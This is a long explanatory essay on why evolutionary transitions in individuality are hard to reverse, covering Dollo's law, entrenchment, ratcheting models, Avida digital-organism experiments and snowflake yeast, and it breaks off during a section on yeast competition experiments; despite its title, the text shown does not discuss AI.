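# Why evolutionary transitions in individuality are hard to reverse, and whether dependence on AI could be too

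## What it means for a transition to be irreversible

An evolutionary transition in individuality is a change in which formerly independent organisms become parts of a new organism that reproduces and evolves as a unit. The eukaryotic cell, the kind that makes up animals, plants and fungi, began when two simpler cells, an archaeon and a bacterium, merged. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria that supply the cell with energy. Animals evolved from cells that fed and divided on their own. Honeybee colonies evolved from solitary insects. One queen now lays nearly all the eggs, while the workers feed her and raise the young, and neither can keep a colony going without the other.

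Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, follows the biologist David Queller in calling a transition fraternal if it unites like units, as in bodies and insect colonies, and egalitarian if it unites unlike ones, as in the eukaryotic cell. This difference affects any return to independence. A body cell descends from a cell that did everything for itself, and it usually still carries the whole genome. The two partners in the first eukaryotic cell were different organisms from the start, and each could drop tasks that the other performed.

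Reversion is the evolutionary return of a part to independent life, and an organism that has made this return is a revertant. Some definitions of a transition rule out reversion. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) requires that the parts can replicate only within the larger unit and that there is little conflict among them. Under this definition, a group whose parts could still leave would not count as having made the transition. Why parts do not leave becomes an empirical question if we start earlier, with groups whose members could still leave, and ask how they lost the ability.

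Whether parts stay or leave depends on fitness, the rate at which a type produces descendants in a given environment, compared with its rivals. Small differences compound, so a type that starts as one cell in a hundred and produces 10 per cent more descendants per generation than its rival makes up half the population after about 48 generations. A different type can become the fitter one when the environment changes. *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting* (Libby, Conlin and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a green alga, *Desmodesmus subspicatus*, which forms colonies when it senses chemicals from the water fleas that eat it. Colonies do better while the water fleas are present, but single cells displace them once the water fleas are gone.

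Selection can also work at several levels at once, because cells compete with each other while their groups also compete. Early in a transition, a group's success is the sum of its cells' success. Later, groups vary, pass on their differences and leave unequal numbers of daughter groups, and biologists then treat the group as an organism.

### Easy to gain, apparently hard to lose

Simple groups of cells evolve readily. Multicellularity is usually said to have evolved at least 25 separate times. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a 2022 book on multicellularity, Ratcliff, Conlin and Herron trace that figure to a 2004 analysis and think the true number is far higher, since multicellularity appears to have evolved at least 25 times in the green algae alone. In yeast, one mutation is enough to keep dividing cells together in clusters. If multicellularity is so easy to achieve, Libby and colleagues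 ask, "shouldn't it also be easy to lose?"

A lineage can often gain something by losing multicellularity. The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* evolves a mat-forming type that can colonise the surface of a liquid. Eric Libby, a mathematical biologist, and colleagues report that this type is 20 per cent less fit than its single-celled ancestor wherever reaching the surface brings no benefit. Single-celled organisms also do well in general. Libby observed in NASA's *How Did Multicellular Life Evolve?* (2017) that they are much more abundant than multicellular ones and have existed for at least 2 billion years longer. Yet biologists know of no animal lineage that has returned to living as free single cells in the roughly 600 million years since animals appeared.

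The comparison is imperfect because most of the 25 origins produced simple clumps of cells, and animals are far more complex. Libby thinks the first multicellular organisms were "only a mutation away" from single-celled life. Either something in the evolution from that stage to today's animals removed the opportunity to return, or the opportunity has been missing for some other reason.

### Reversion and selfish cells

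Biologists who studied the stability of new organisms long worried about a different threat, conflict inside the group. A cell lineage that multiplies at the expense of its neighbours can spread within a body even as it ruins the body, as cancer does. Many features of multicellular life limit this danger. Most animals start from a single cell, so their cells are nearly identical genetically and have little to gain by competing. Many animals also set aside, early in development, the cells that will become eggs and sperm.

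Reversion to single-celled life differs from cancer. Tumour cells escape the body's controls but still live off the body and almost always die with it, whereas a cell that reverts must leave, survive on its own and found a lineage. The causes also differ. Conflict between cells, as in cancer, can arise in an environment that favours groups, while reversion becomes a threat when conditions change and single cells do better. After such a change, even a group of identical, perfectly cooperative cells could give way to single-celled descendants.

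Conflict within a group and reversion to independent life are separate problems, as the insects that West and colleagues classify show. Social aphids have negligible conflict within the group, but their reproductive females can still breed if the soldiers are gone, so nothing holds the group together permanently. *Melipona* stingless bees depend on one another completely but still have substantial conflict within the colony. In simple groups, the two problems can occur together. Single cells that arise in a *Pseudomonas* mat and make none of the glue that holds it together are cheats while they stay, and they can destroy the mat. They are also revertants, because they can live without it.

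### Four explanations for a missing reversion

If no revertant of some lineage is known, there are four possible reasons.

- Revertants do badly. A part breaks away, but life in the group has changed its ancestors so much that it survives or reproduces poorly alone, even in conditions where its solitary relatives thrive.
- Mutation rarely produces them. A free-living form might do well, but no likely mutation or combination of mutations leads to one.
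- The environment never favours them. A workable revertant could arise, but wherever the lineage lives, groups beat loners, or species that never joined a group already occupy the places where a loner could live.
- They arise and die out unseen. Reversion happens, perhaps repeatedly, and the resulting lineages vanish without leaving living descendants or a fossil that anyone recognises.

More than one of these can be true of the same lineage, and each needs its own evidence. To test whether revertants do badly, researchers can grow a part alone in conditions that suit its solitary relatives. How rare revertants are depends heavily on how many mutations a return requires. Suppose, for illustration, that one cell division in a billion produces a mutation that frees the cell. An animal with trillions of cells would produce thousands of such cells as it grew, so rarity could hardly explain why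 none had founded a lineage. If a cell needed two independent mutations, each that rare, the chance of getting both in one division would be one in a billion billion.

An experimenter can test the role of the environment by moving groups into conditions that favour single cells and watching whether they revert. The hardest possibility to rule out is that some lineages reverted and then died out unseen, because a family tree of living species has no branches for lineages without living descendants. A history of many short-lived reversions can therefore look just like a history of none. In *Challenging and redefining Dollo's law of evolution*, Jackman, Lynch and Gibert (2025) warn of the opposite error. When a trait affects how often lineages split or die out, they write, the usual methods may wrongly conclude that a lost trait has evolved again.

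### Dollo's law

In 1893 the Belgian palaeontologist Louis Dollo proposed the best-known principle of irreversibility, that no organism ever "returns exactly to a former state", even when the conditions of its earlier life come back unchanged. Dollo ruled out only an exact return, but George Gaylord Simpson, a later palaeontologist, simplified this to the rule that evolution does not reverse and lost structures cannot reappear. Forni, Fusco and colleagues (2026) note in *Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits* that biologists now tend to count any reappearance of a lost trait as a violation, mostly without asking how closely the new version resembles the old.

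The law, as it is now read, has many exceptions. Some Eurasian lynxes have a second lower molar that all other living cats lack. Stick insects appear to have descended from a wingless ancestor and regained wings several times, and one frog species has teeth in its lower jaw even though its ancestors lacked them for more than 200 million years. Forni and colleagues also list the return of recently multicellular yeast to single-celled life.

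These returns are possible because a lineage can lose a trait without losing all the genes behind it. A gene with no remaining function decays. According to one estimate that Jackman and colleagues discuss, a silenced gene is past recovery after about 6 million years. Another puts the limit at 8 million years, or 16 to 24 million at the outside. But most vertebrate genes have several functions, so when a trait is lost, selection preserves its genes for their other functions. The ancestors of zebrafish lost their mouth teeth at least 50 million years ago, but when researchers put a piece of zebrafish regulatory DNA into the Mexican tetra, it switched on a gene in the tetra's mouth teeth. Zebrafish still grow teeth in the throat, and Jackman and colleagues propose that a lost structure can return only where a related one survives.

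If the same holds for cells in a body, the genes most at risk are the ones that only a solitary cell uses. Every body cell still has to make proteins, and most have to divide at some point, so selection maintains the genes for both. A revertant also only has to live alone, which doesn't require it to match its single-celled ancestor. Dollo's original claim is therefore compatible with any number of reversions and cannot by itself explain why they are missing.

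### Contingent irreversibility

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry claimed that after a transition, entities that could once replicate independently "can replicate only as part of a larger whole" (quoted in *The origin of multicellularity in cyanobacteria*). They called the process behind this contingent irreversibility. The biologist Mark Pagel explained in his review of the book, *Selfish rebels in a parliament of genes* (Times Higher Education, 1995), that an entity that has replicated inside a larger whole for long enough may lose the ability to replicate on its own. His example was the mitochondrion, which would now perish outside the cell.

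"Contingent" means that no general law forbids a return. The ability was lost through accidents of history, such as the loss of a gene whose work a partner already did, and a different history might have preserved it. The term describes the outcome but gives little information about its cause. It applies both to a lineage whose revertants do badly and to one in which mutation hardly ever produces them. Papoli Yazdi, Siddiq and colleagues still describe the process by which self-sufficient cells became wholly dependent on one another as poorly understood in *The Evolution of Interdependent Cell Cycles During the Transition to Multicellularity*.

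### Entrenchment

The philosopher William Wimsatt offered a more general mechanism. Wimsatt and Schank (2004), in *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, represent an organism as a network of parts, processes and events, with arrows from each node to the nodes it affects. A node's generative entrenchment is the amount of the network downstream of it. Changing a node is more likely to break something when many other nodes depend on it. In the simplest models, where the effects on fitness multiply, the probability that a change is an improvement falls exponentially with the number of downstream nodes.

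A feature can become hard to undo because many later features depend on it, even if each of them would probably still work without it. Suppose that 20 features depend on an earlier one, and that each has a 0.9 probability of still working if the earlier one is undone, independently of the rest. The probability that all 20 still work is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. With 5 dependent features it would be about 0.59, and with 50 about 0.005.

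Wimsatt and Schank tested the idea by altering a simulation by the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman. The original had a population of 100 gene networks, each with 20 genes and 20 connections, and applied the same penalty for losing any correct connection. After 1,000 generations of mutation and selection, about 45 per cent of the correct connections had gone. Wimsatt and Schank made the penalty larger for connections with more genes downstream. Their networks lost a similar share of connections, but almost all the lost connections had few genes downstream. The heavily entrenched ones survived, even when selection for them was not much stronger than for those that disappeared.

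Entrenchment makes change unlikely but not impossible. Duplicate parts, backup systems and self-contained modules reduce the number of things that depend on any one feature. Some amphibians, sea squirts and sea urchins have evolved changes to early stages of development on which a great deal should depend, and Wimsatt and Schank acknowledge that their simple models do not account for these cases. A cell that leaves an animal has no use for a working heart, so most of what would break does not matter to it. The difficulty of reversion therefore depends on how many of the functions a lone cell needs have come to rely on the group.

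In the wider sense that applies to transitions, a change is entrenched when later changes have come to depend on it, so that undoing it is difficult or impossible. In 2014 Libby and Ratcliff proposed that cells in early groups become entrenched in group life through ratcheting, a process in which changes that spread within the group make return to independent life less rewarding (type 1) or less likely (type 2). Ratcliff's example, in Georgia Tech's *Ratcheting the evolution of multicellularity* (2014), is programmed cell death, which kills a solitary organism but can be used by a group to remove damaged cells or to regulate the size and number of its offspring. Muller's ratchet is a different process, in which harmful mutations accumulate in populations that reproduce without sex.

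## The ratchet model and its test in digital organisms

Biologists generally accept that multicellularity began with clusters of cells, and that some clusters did better than others because of their traits. In 2014, Libby and Ratcliff proposed ratcheting as a possible explanation of what happened next, when cells lost their autonomy and came to rely on one another. Little evidence of this stage remains, because the known origins of multicellularity happened hundreds of millions of years ago and few intermediate forms survive.

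In 2016, Libby and colleagues used a mathematical model to study how strong such a ratchet would be and how long it would need to run, two questions the proposal had left open. Several of the same researchers have also studied self-replicating computer programs that evolve in groups and can come to depend on the group without being programmed to.

### Two types of cell and two environments

The model has independent cells, which live alone, and group cells, which live in clusters. When a cell divides, there is a small chance that it switches type. The environment has two states, one that favours groups and one that favours single cells. A cell starts with a fitness of 1 in the environment that suits it and 1 − c in the other, where c is the fitness a cell loses by being the wrong type. If c is 0.1, group cells reproduce 10 per cent more slowly than independent cells when the environment favours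 single cells.

Each round of the simulation starts with 100 cells and ends when there are 100,000, which takes about ten doublings. The computer picks the next cell to divide at random, with each cell's chance proportional to its fitness. For instance, with one independent cell of fitness 1 and two group cells of fitness 0.9, the independent cell divides next with probability 1/2.8, or about 0.36. The next round then starts with 100 cells chosen at random from the 100,000.

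One division in a thousand produces a beneficial mutation. The fitness gain follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/35, or about 0.029, so small gains are more common than large ones. A round has 99,900 divisions, which produce about 100 beneficial mutations. Most of these are soon lost, because only one cell in a thousand enters the next round. A mutation that raises a group cell's fitness by s in the environment that favours groups also raises it by s/5 in the environment that favours single cells, since some improvements help everywhere.

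The ratchet adds one rule to the model. A mutation that adds s to the fitness of a group cell subtracts s from the fitness of any independent cell that later descends from it, in both environments. The harm appears only when a descendant reverts to living alone. The rule also works in the opposite direction, so independent cells that adapt to living alone become worse at living in a group. The ratchet's direction therefore depends on the environment in which the population has been evolving.

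### Type 1 ratcheting, worked through

Suppose that a lineage of group cells picks up several beneficial mutations whose gains add up to S. The rules above then give these fitnesses:

| | Environment that favours groups | Environment that favours single cells |
|---|---|---|
| Group cell | 1 + S | 1 − c + S/5 |
| Independent cell descended from it | 1 − c − S | 1 − S |

In the environment that favours single cells, a revertant's advantage over the group cells around it is (1 − S) − (1 − c + S/5) = c − 1.2S. The advantage disappears when S reaches c/1.2. For c = 0.1, this takes a total gain of about 0.083, or about three mutations of average size. It takes about six for c = 0.2, the fitness loss in *Pseudomonas* mats, and about fifteen for c = 0.5. These mutation counts are calculated from the paper's fitness tables, not taken from its simulations. They are probably a little high, because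 the mutations that spread through a population tend to be larger than average.

Without the ratchet rule, the revertant's fitness would stay at 1 and its advantage would be c − 0.2S. Closing a gap of 0.1 would then take about eighteen average mutations instead of three. The harm to independent cells therefore accounts for five-sixths of the effect. The rest comes from group cells becoming better all-round competitors.

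A ratchet helps groups long before it eliminates the revertants' advantage. The time revertants need to take over is roughly inversely proportional to that advantage, so halving the advantage about doubles the time. If the environment changes back to favoring groups before the revertants take over, the groups survive.

To measure this delay, Libby and colleagues let populations evolve for different lengths of time in the environment that favours groups. They then switched to the other environment and counted the rounds until independent cells made up 99 per cent of the population. Without ratcheting, more time in groups added little to the delay. It only removed the independent cells already present, so revertants had to arise anew. The delay grew much more with time in groups when there was ratcheting. By chance, groups in some runs lasted three to five times as long as the median. In simulations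 where mutations pushed the fitness of independent cells below that of group cells in both environments, some populations still had group cells when the researchers stopped the run after 300 rounds.

Raising c from 0.1 to 0.5 removed any visible difference between populations with and without ratcheting. This is probably because three average mutations remove the whole of an advantage of 0.1 but only about a fifth of an advantage of 0.5. At 0.5, revertants with three such mutations are still about 77 per cent fitter than the group cells around them (about 0.91 against 0.52), so they take over quickly. But the result depends on the size of the simulation. More beneficial mutations arise in larger populations, and fewer are lost. Many microbial populations are far larger than the simulated 100,000 cells, so a ratchet might still work in them at a high c. The result means that type 1 ratcheting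 works best where solitary life was only slightly better to begin with.

### Type 2 ratcheting

A lineage can also become stuck in groups because its cells produce fewer revertants. It might lose a gene that solitary life requires, or its genes might change so that returning takes several mutations instead of one. Either change could be a side effect of mutations that spread for other reasons. Libby and colleagues show that selection can also favour a lower switch rate directly.

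This is because independent cells leave few descendants while conditions favour groups. Let p be the probability that a dividing group cell produces an independent cell. In the extreme case where independent cells leave no descendants, the population after t steps is 2(2 − p)^(t−1) times its starting size. After ten steps, a lineage that never produces independent cells (p = 0) has grown 1,024-fold. A lineage with p = 0.1 has grown about 645-fold, 37 per cent less, and one with p = 0.001 about 1,019-fold, less than half a per cent below the maximum.

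Most of the benefit of lowering the switch rate therefore comes early, and selection weakens as the rate approaches zero. In the simulations, populations that started with a switch rate of 0.1 evolved rates of about 0.001, whether the penalty for being the wrong type was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.9. In a population of 100,000, the remaining benefit was too small for selection to push the rates much lower.

That limits what direct selection can explain. A rate of 0.1, or even 0.001, is high for a mutation that disables a particular gene, and is closer to what one would expect if cells could switch back and forth through some regulatory mechanism. If a lineage already reverts only once in a million divisions, cutting the rate to zero would raise its growth by about one part in two million per step. Selection could hardly act on such a small difference. Any further drop in the rate would probably have to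 be a side effect of another change, such as the decay of a gene that has no use in the group.

### How each type promotes the other

The two types of ratcheting suit different conditions. A few mutations can easily close a small fitness gap between group and independent cells, so a small gap favours type 1. A large gap makes every switch to the wrong cell type very harmful to fitness, so it favours type 2. A lineage can undergo both, because each type can create the conditions for the other to begin.

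When an environment alternates between its two states every ten generations and the penalty for being the wrong type is 0.1 in both, neither type has an overall advantage, and a lineage does best by switching often, so that it always has some cells of the right type. Libby and colleagues put the best switch rate at about 0.2. When they lowered the penalty for group cells in the wrong environment to 0.07 and kept the penalty for independent cells at 0.1, the best rate fell to less than one in a million, because group cells then do better over the full cycle and switching mostly wastes offspring. *Microbial evolution in changing environments* (Conlin, 2018), a dissertation that reprints the paper, gives 0.5 instead of 0.2 for the equal-penalty case, but the drop is very large either way.

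Even a very small amount of type 1 ratcheting produces this imbalance. According to the fitness table above, a single mutation of average size lowers the group cell's disadvantage from 0.1 to about 0.066 and raises the independent cell's disadvantage, in the environment that favours groups, from 0.1 to about 0.157. A lineage that used to benefit from being able to live either way would then do better to stay in groups.

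Help in the other direction is weaker. A lower switch rate keeps more of the population in groups, so group cells have more divisions in which a useful mutation might occur. The chance that a beneficial mutation is larger than c is e^(−35c). In n divisions, with mutation rate m, the chance of at least one such mutation is 1 − (1 − e^(−35c))^(nm). The odds of closing a gap of 0.5 with one mutation are 2.4 times as high for a lineage that rarely switches as for one that switches at every division, and the odds of closing a gap of 0.75 are 3 times as high.

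These factors are largest where the mutations needed are rarest. About 3 per cent of beneficial mutations are larger than 0.1, but only about one in 40 million is larger than 0.5. With 100 beneficial mutations per round, a population of the size in the model would wait about 400,000 rounds for a mutation larger than 0.5, and a factor of 2.4 does not shorten that wait very much. Type 2 ratcheting can speed up type 1, but not enough to make it likely when the gap is very large.

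### What the model leaves out

The most important assumption is that every mutation that helps in a group does equal harm outside it. The model shows what follows if such mutations exist, but it gives no evidence that they are common. If only one beneficial mutation in five did this harm, closing a gap of 0.1 would take about nine average mutations instead of three. Libby and colleagues speculate that traits of this kind could be common early in a transition, because a trait only has to be a disadvantage outside the group to qualify. They call the frequency of these traits an empirical question. Their candidates include the higher rates of cell death that evolve in clusters of yeast, and changes in how often the cells of volvocine algae divide. They suggest testing a candidate by adding or removing the trait and competing cells with and without it, once in groups and once alone.

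The model also has no groups, only a number attached to each cell that represents living in one, and group cells compete with independent cells for the same resources. But the benefit of living in a real group often depends on how the cells are arranged. Yeast cells digest sucrose outside the cell and absorb the resulting sugars. A cluster keeps enough of this sugar nearby to grow, but at low density a lone cell loses too much to grow. In that environment a revertant fails even if its genes are identical to those of its solitary ancestor. Physical structure can also determine how easily cells leave. The loose mats of *Pseudomonas* allow frequent reversions, while a body that encloses its cells, or in which only some cells reproduce, might prevent them.

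Finally, some organisms need to be able to return to single-celled life. The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives as separate amoebae while food lasts. When food runs out, the amoebae gather into a slug that travels and produces spores, and each spore releases an amoeba that can colonise a new place. Ratcheting in either direction would harm the species. A mutation that improved the slug but ruined the amoeba, for example, would remove the benefit of forming a slug.

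### Which life cycles let a ratchet turn

The slime mould suggests that whether a ratchet can start depends on how groups form and reproduce. Conlin includes a model of this question, also published as *Nascent life cycles and the emergence of higher-level individuality* (Ratcliff, Herron and colleagues, 2017). It follows a single mutation that changes the success of cells by s_c and the success of groups by s_g. A ratcheting mutation has a positive s_g and a negative s_c, so it helps groups and harms cells. The harm applies whenever cells compete with one another, whereas in the 2016 model it applies only after a reversion.

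The model compares three life cycles. In the aggregative cycle, cells grow alone and then gather at random into groups, as some yeasts do. In the alternating clonal cycle, cells also spend time alone, but each group grows from one cell, as in *Pseudomonas* mats. In the strictly multicellular cycle, cells never live alone, and a group reproduces by breaking into smaller groups.

In the alternating clonal life cycle, cells first compete individually, which multiplies the ratio of mutant cells to other cells by 1 + s_c. Each cell then founds a group of identical cells, and competition between groups multiplies the ratio by 1 + s_g. The mutation spreads only if the product of these factors exceeds 1, so a ratcheting mutation must help groups more than it harms cells. If it lowers cell fitness by 5 per cent and raises group fitness by 10 per cent, the ratio changes by a factor of 0.95 × 1.10,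 or 1.045, per cycle, so the mutation spreads. If both effects are 5 per cent, the factor is 0.9975 and the mutation slowly disappears.

When cells gather at random, even a large benefit to the group is usually not enough. For example, a mutation might carry the same 5 per cent disadvantage and give a 10 per cent benefit to a group of five made up entirely of mutants. While the mutation is rare, a mutant typically lands among four cells without it. The group then gains only 2 per cent, which the other members share, while the mutant still bears its full 5 per cent disadvantage. Conlin and co-authors never saw a ratcheting mutation spread in this life cycle under any conditions they tried.

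The strictly multicellular life cycle fixed such mutations most readily. The simulated groups were filaments, chains of cells that grow and break into equal pieces. A mutation that starts in a cell at one end stays in a block of neighbouring cells, so after a break at most one piece contains both mutant and normal cells, and the two types compete directly only in that piece. For any positive benefit to groups, the researchers found some number of pieces at which the mutation spread.

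This does not make filaments better at evolving in general. When a mutation helped both cells and groups, it spread fastest in the alternating clonal life cycle and often slowest in filaments, where cells had little chance to benefit from competing with one another. A life cycle without a solitary stage shields harmful side effects from selection, so traits that make solitary life difficult accumulate easily.

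Animals, land plants and the other lineages with complex bodies develop clonally and lack a long-lasting solitary stage, as the model predicts. But they may not have started with the life cycles they have today, and very few fossils record their origins. Conlin and co-authors suggest that fossils could test the idea, since the ancestors of complex organisms should already have developed clonally from single cells.

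### Programs that stopped working alone

In the models described so far, researchers decide in advance which mutations harm a lone cell. Digital evolution avoids this. In Avida, the software behind most of these experiments, an organism is a short computer program that copies itself. Copying errors change its instructions, and programs that gather resources and reproduce faster leave more descendants. Programs gather resources by performing logical operations on numbers, called tasks, such as switching every digit in a string of zeros and ones to its opposite. Researchers choose the tasks and rewards but do not write the solutions. They can also trace every ancestor of a program, run the same history many times, and delete an instruction to find out what it does. Biologists can do little of this with organisms whose transition happened hundreds of millions of years ago.

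*The Evolution of Division of Labor in Digital Organisms* (Goldsby, 2011) used the system to study the cost of switching between tasks. A honeybee that changes from foraging to nursing has to move to another part of the hive, and its glands have to change before it can feed the brood. Economists since Adam Smith have suggested that such costs favour specialists. Each group consisted of genetically identical programs on a small grid. Each of nine tasks gave access to a separate, limited resource, so a group did best when its members performed many different tasks. A group that had collected 500 units of resource replicated as a whole and replaced another group.

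The programs could meet this demand as generalists or as specialists. Goldsby ran 50 trials with no penalty for changing tasks, 50 with a penalty of 25 processor cycles and 50 with a penalty of 50 cycles. Goldsby measured division of labour as the mutual information between individuals and tasks, which is zero if knowing which individual acted does not help predict which task it performed. The average score was 0.49 without a penalty, 0.79 with the 25-cycle penalty and 1.09 with the 50-cycle penalty. Groups performed about five or six kinds of task in all three cases, so the difference came from how they divided the work.

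The effect was weaker in some settings. When groups needed 1,000 units to replicate, scores were high even without a penalty, at 0.76, and rose only to 0.91 with the largest penalty. Such groups had to wait for new resources to flow in, so they benefited from having different members work on different tasks at the same time. A penalty for switching tasks is therefore sufficient for division of labour to evolve, but not necessary.

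Specialisation did not require different genes. In an environment with 25 possible roles, one group filled 24 of them with copies of a single program. Each copy read its column and row on a five-by-five grid and took the role numbered column plus five times row, so a copy in column 3 and row 2 took role 13. Like a body cell with a complete genome, each copy still had the instructions for other roles and would have used them in a different position.

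Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012), in *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor and shifts in individuality*, also found that when switching costs were high, individuals in many cases could no longer perform tasks without other members of their group. The experiments in Goldsby's dissertation suggest this could happen if programs wait for a neighbour's message before they start work, since no message comes when they are alone. Deleting the instructions for sending and reading messages cut the typical division-of-labour score in the nine-task environment from 1.05 to zero, and many groups could no longer gather enough resources to replicate in the time allowed.

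The experiment neither built in dependence nor rewarded it directly, but its design made solitary abilities likely to decay. Groups replicated as wholes, so a program could not leave to found a solitary lineage, and it was at no disadvantage if it became useless alone. The results show that division of labour can produce dependence once groups are already the units that reproduce, but not that dependence would keep programs in a group they were free to leave.

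### Dirty work and body cells

Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis*, gave the programs a more serious reason to specialise. The chemistry that supplies cells with energy can also damage their DNA. Under the hypothesis, a multicellular organism could avoid passing on this damage if some cells (the soma) did the harmful work while others (the germ) stayed inactive and founded the next generation.

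The digital world held 400 multicells, each with up to 25 cells. One of the nine tasks was harmless. Performing any of the other eight could change instructions in the cell's own program, and the researchers set the probability that each instruction would change. When a multicell had gathered enough resources, a randomly chosen eligible cell from it founded a new multicell. Cells were eligible by default, but a mutation could add an instruction that made a cell and all its descendants within the multicell ineligible. The first multicells had no ineligible cells and performed only the harmless task.

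Body cells evolved at intermediate levels of damage. When each damaging task had a 0.00075 probability of mutating each instruction in a cell's program, about 72 per cent of cells, averaged over 30 runs, lost the ability to found a new multicell. These body cells did 99 per cent of the damaging work. A typical body cell performed a damaging task about 64 times, and a typical germ cell less than once. In a program of 100 instructions, the length used in Goldsby's earlier experiments, that would mean about five mutations in each body cell and about one for every twenty germ cells.

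In every run, work became unequal first, while all the cells could still found new multicells. The hardest-working cells became ineligible only later. When the researchers spread the damage evenly across all eligible cells, which removed the benefit of unequal work, only about 6 per cent of cells became ineligible.

Specialisation also let multicells perform tasks that undifferentiated ones rarely could. In an environment where some tasks were much more damaging than others, 27 of 30 populations evolved body cells, and 24 of those 27 evolved to perform the most damaging task. When the researchers prevented cells from becoming ineligible, only 3 of 30 populations evolved to perform that task, and they did so far less often. This resembles entrenchment as Wimsatt and Schank describe it, because a multicell that depends on tasks that destroy the programs performing them can't easily do without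 its body cells.

Multicells with body cells aged faster. Late in life, they gathered resources at about 18 per cent of their youthful rate, compared with about 40 per cent for multicells that could not evolve body cells. An old body cell is therefore poorly suited to living alone, because its program has accumulated mutations. A germ cell's program is still nearly intact, but it contains instructions for making a multicell whose body cells do the work.

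Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues also tested whether cheats could destroy the arrangement. They altered some of the cells in evolved populations by removing the instruction that makes cells ineligible to found new multicells. These cells did well at first because they were now eligible, but they passed on damaged programs and eventually died out. The altered cells stayed in the group, so the experiment tested conflict within it. Testing whether a single cell could do well outside the group required a world in which single cells and groups competed.

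The researchers chose how much harm each task did, and the outcome depended heavily on that choice. When tasks did no damage, there was no reason to separate germ from soma. At the two highest levels of damage, cells that tried the harmful tasks wrecked their programs before a division of labour could evolve, and body cells became less common. Limited resources also mattered, because when the harmless task gave access to unlimited resources, the multicells did not evolve to do the harmful tasks or produce many body cells. Digital evolution can show that a trade-off is enough to produce body cells, but only measurements on living cells can show whether they face one in the right range.

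### Letting digital cells revert

Conlin, Goldsby and colleagues (2023) tested revertants themselves in *Division of labor promotes the entrenchment of multicellularity*. According to the documentation of *AvidaMT*, the software they built for the study, a dividing cell can either send its daughter away to start a new organism or keep it in the same body. Different instructions control the two outcomes. A single-celled organism runs only the first kind of instruction, and becomes multicellular when a mutation makes it run the second kind as well. A mutation that stops a multicell's descendants from keeping their daughters therefore produces a revertant.

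The cells again faced a trade-off between productive work and an undamaged program, and multicells often evolved a division of labour between germ and soma. Revertants from these differentiated multicells tended to be less fit than their multicellular ancestors because a single cell cannot separate work from reproduction. It passes on the same program that does the damaging work, so it must either work less or leave damaged offspring.

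This is type 1 ratcheting without the 2016 model's central assumption that a mutation useful in a group must harm a lone cell by the same amount. Revertants were at a disadvantage because of the division of labour that had evolved. This disadvantage did not require many separate harmful mutations, since a single change in which cells do the work can leave a lone cell with a program that suits only a group.

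But a revertant can be less fit than its multicellular ancestors for two reasons. It might be worse at living alone than the single cells its lineage came from, as in the 2016 model, where each gain in the group lowers the fitness of a lone cell. Or it might live alone just as well as they did but be outcompeted because multicells have improved so much. In the second case, a change in the environment could make reversion viable again. If the damaging tasks became harmless, for example, a single cell could do all the work and still pass on an intact program, and multicells would lose the main benefit of having body cells. A revertant would then fail only if its lineage had lost something else that a solitary cell needs.

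## Snowflake yeast, which evolved groups and lost them again

Brewer's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, usually lives as single cells and can go through several generations a day, so researchers can watch it evolve into groups, then change the conditions and see whether it evolves back. Unlike in the digital experiments, nobody chose how much a yeast cell gains or loses by living in a group.

William Ratcliff, Michael Travisano and colleagues described the founding experiment in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity* (2012). They started ten yeast populations from one clone and grew them in liquid. Once a day they let the yeast settle and moved only the cells that reached the bottom first into fresh medium. Clumps sink faster than single cells, so cells that stuck together were more likely to survive the transfer. Within 60 days, all ten populations had evolved branching clusters,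 now known as snowflake yeast.

The clusters form because cells fail to separate. A yeast cell reproduces by growing a bud, and enzymes then digest the wall between mother and daughter. The gene *ACE2* codes for a protein that switches on several of these enzymes. If a mutation disables *ACE2*, the daughter stays attached, and so do its own daughters. According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, clusters can evolve in as little as seven days because this single mutation is enough to produce them. *Genomic sequencing reveals convergent adaptation during experimental evolution in two budding yeast* identifies six genes, including *ACE2*, in which mutations can produce snowflake clusters in brewer's yeast. In a second species, *Kluyveromyces lactis*, *ACE2* mutated in every lineage that evolved clusters under the same selection.

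As a cluster grows, its branches press against one another until a connection snaps, and the piece that breaks off becomes a new cluster. All the cells in that piece descend from the cell at the break, so they are nearly always genetically identical. Snowflake yeast therefore has the strictly multicellular life cycle. In the models described earlier, ratcheting mutations spread most easily in this life cycle.

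### Traits that might hold cells in clusters

Soon after the clusters appeared, the yeast evolved a higher rate of cell death. Ratcliff told The New York Times (2012) that the dying cells "act as weak links". A cluster breaks more easily where a cell has died, and the small pieces it releases grow quickly because most of their cells have room and food. *Geometry shapes evolution of early multicellularity* (2014) used a mathematical model of the branching pattern to examine how so much cell death could benefit the yeast. In the model, cells soon run out of space to add new buds. Selection for clusters of a particular size could then favour more cell death, because the extra deaths increased both the number of clusters and the total number of cells.

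A single cell gets none of this benefit. If 2 per cent of cells died in each generation, a single-celled lineage would have about 18 per cent fewer descendants after ten generations than one with no deaths (0.98^10 is about 0.82). Raised cell death is therefore a good candidate for type 1 ratcheting, but the trait would have to persist after the cell left the group. If cells died only when their neighbours crowded them, a revertant would escape the harm.

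Snowflake yeast also evolved longer cells over about 291 generations, which let clusters grow larger before they broke. *Geometry, packing, and evolutionary paths to increased multicellular size* (2018) reports that the maximum number of cells in a cluster doubled in seven weeks. Longer cells evolved independently in replicate populations, so they are clearly useful in clusters. Being useful in clusters does not by itself make them a ratchet, because a long cell might live alone just as well as a round one.

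### Single cells return on agar plates

In *The Cost of Being Big*, Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano (2018) tested whether clusters would persist once nothing favoured fast settling. They first measured how well five clustered strains, each from a different original population, competed with their single-celled ancestor. They mixed equal volumes of each strain and the ancestor, let them grow for three days with daily transfers, and counted the colonies of each type. The clustered strains were about 10 per cent less fit than the ancestor in shaken liquid and about 20 per cent less fit on agar plates.

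If single cells multiply 200-fold in a day, a competitor that grows 10 per cent more slowly multiplies about 118-fold, and one that grows 20 per cent more slowly multiplies about 69-fold.

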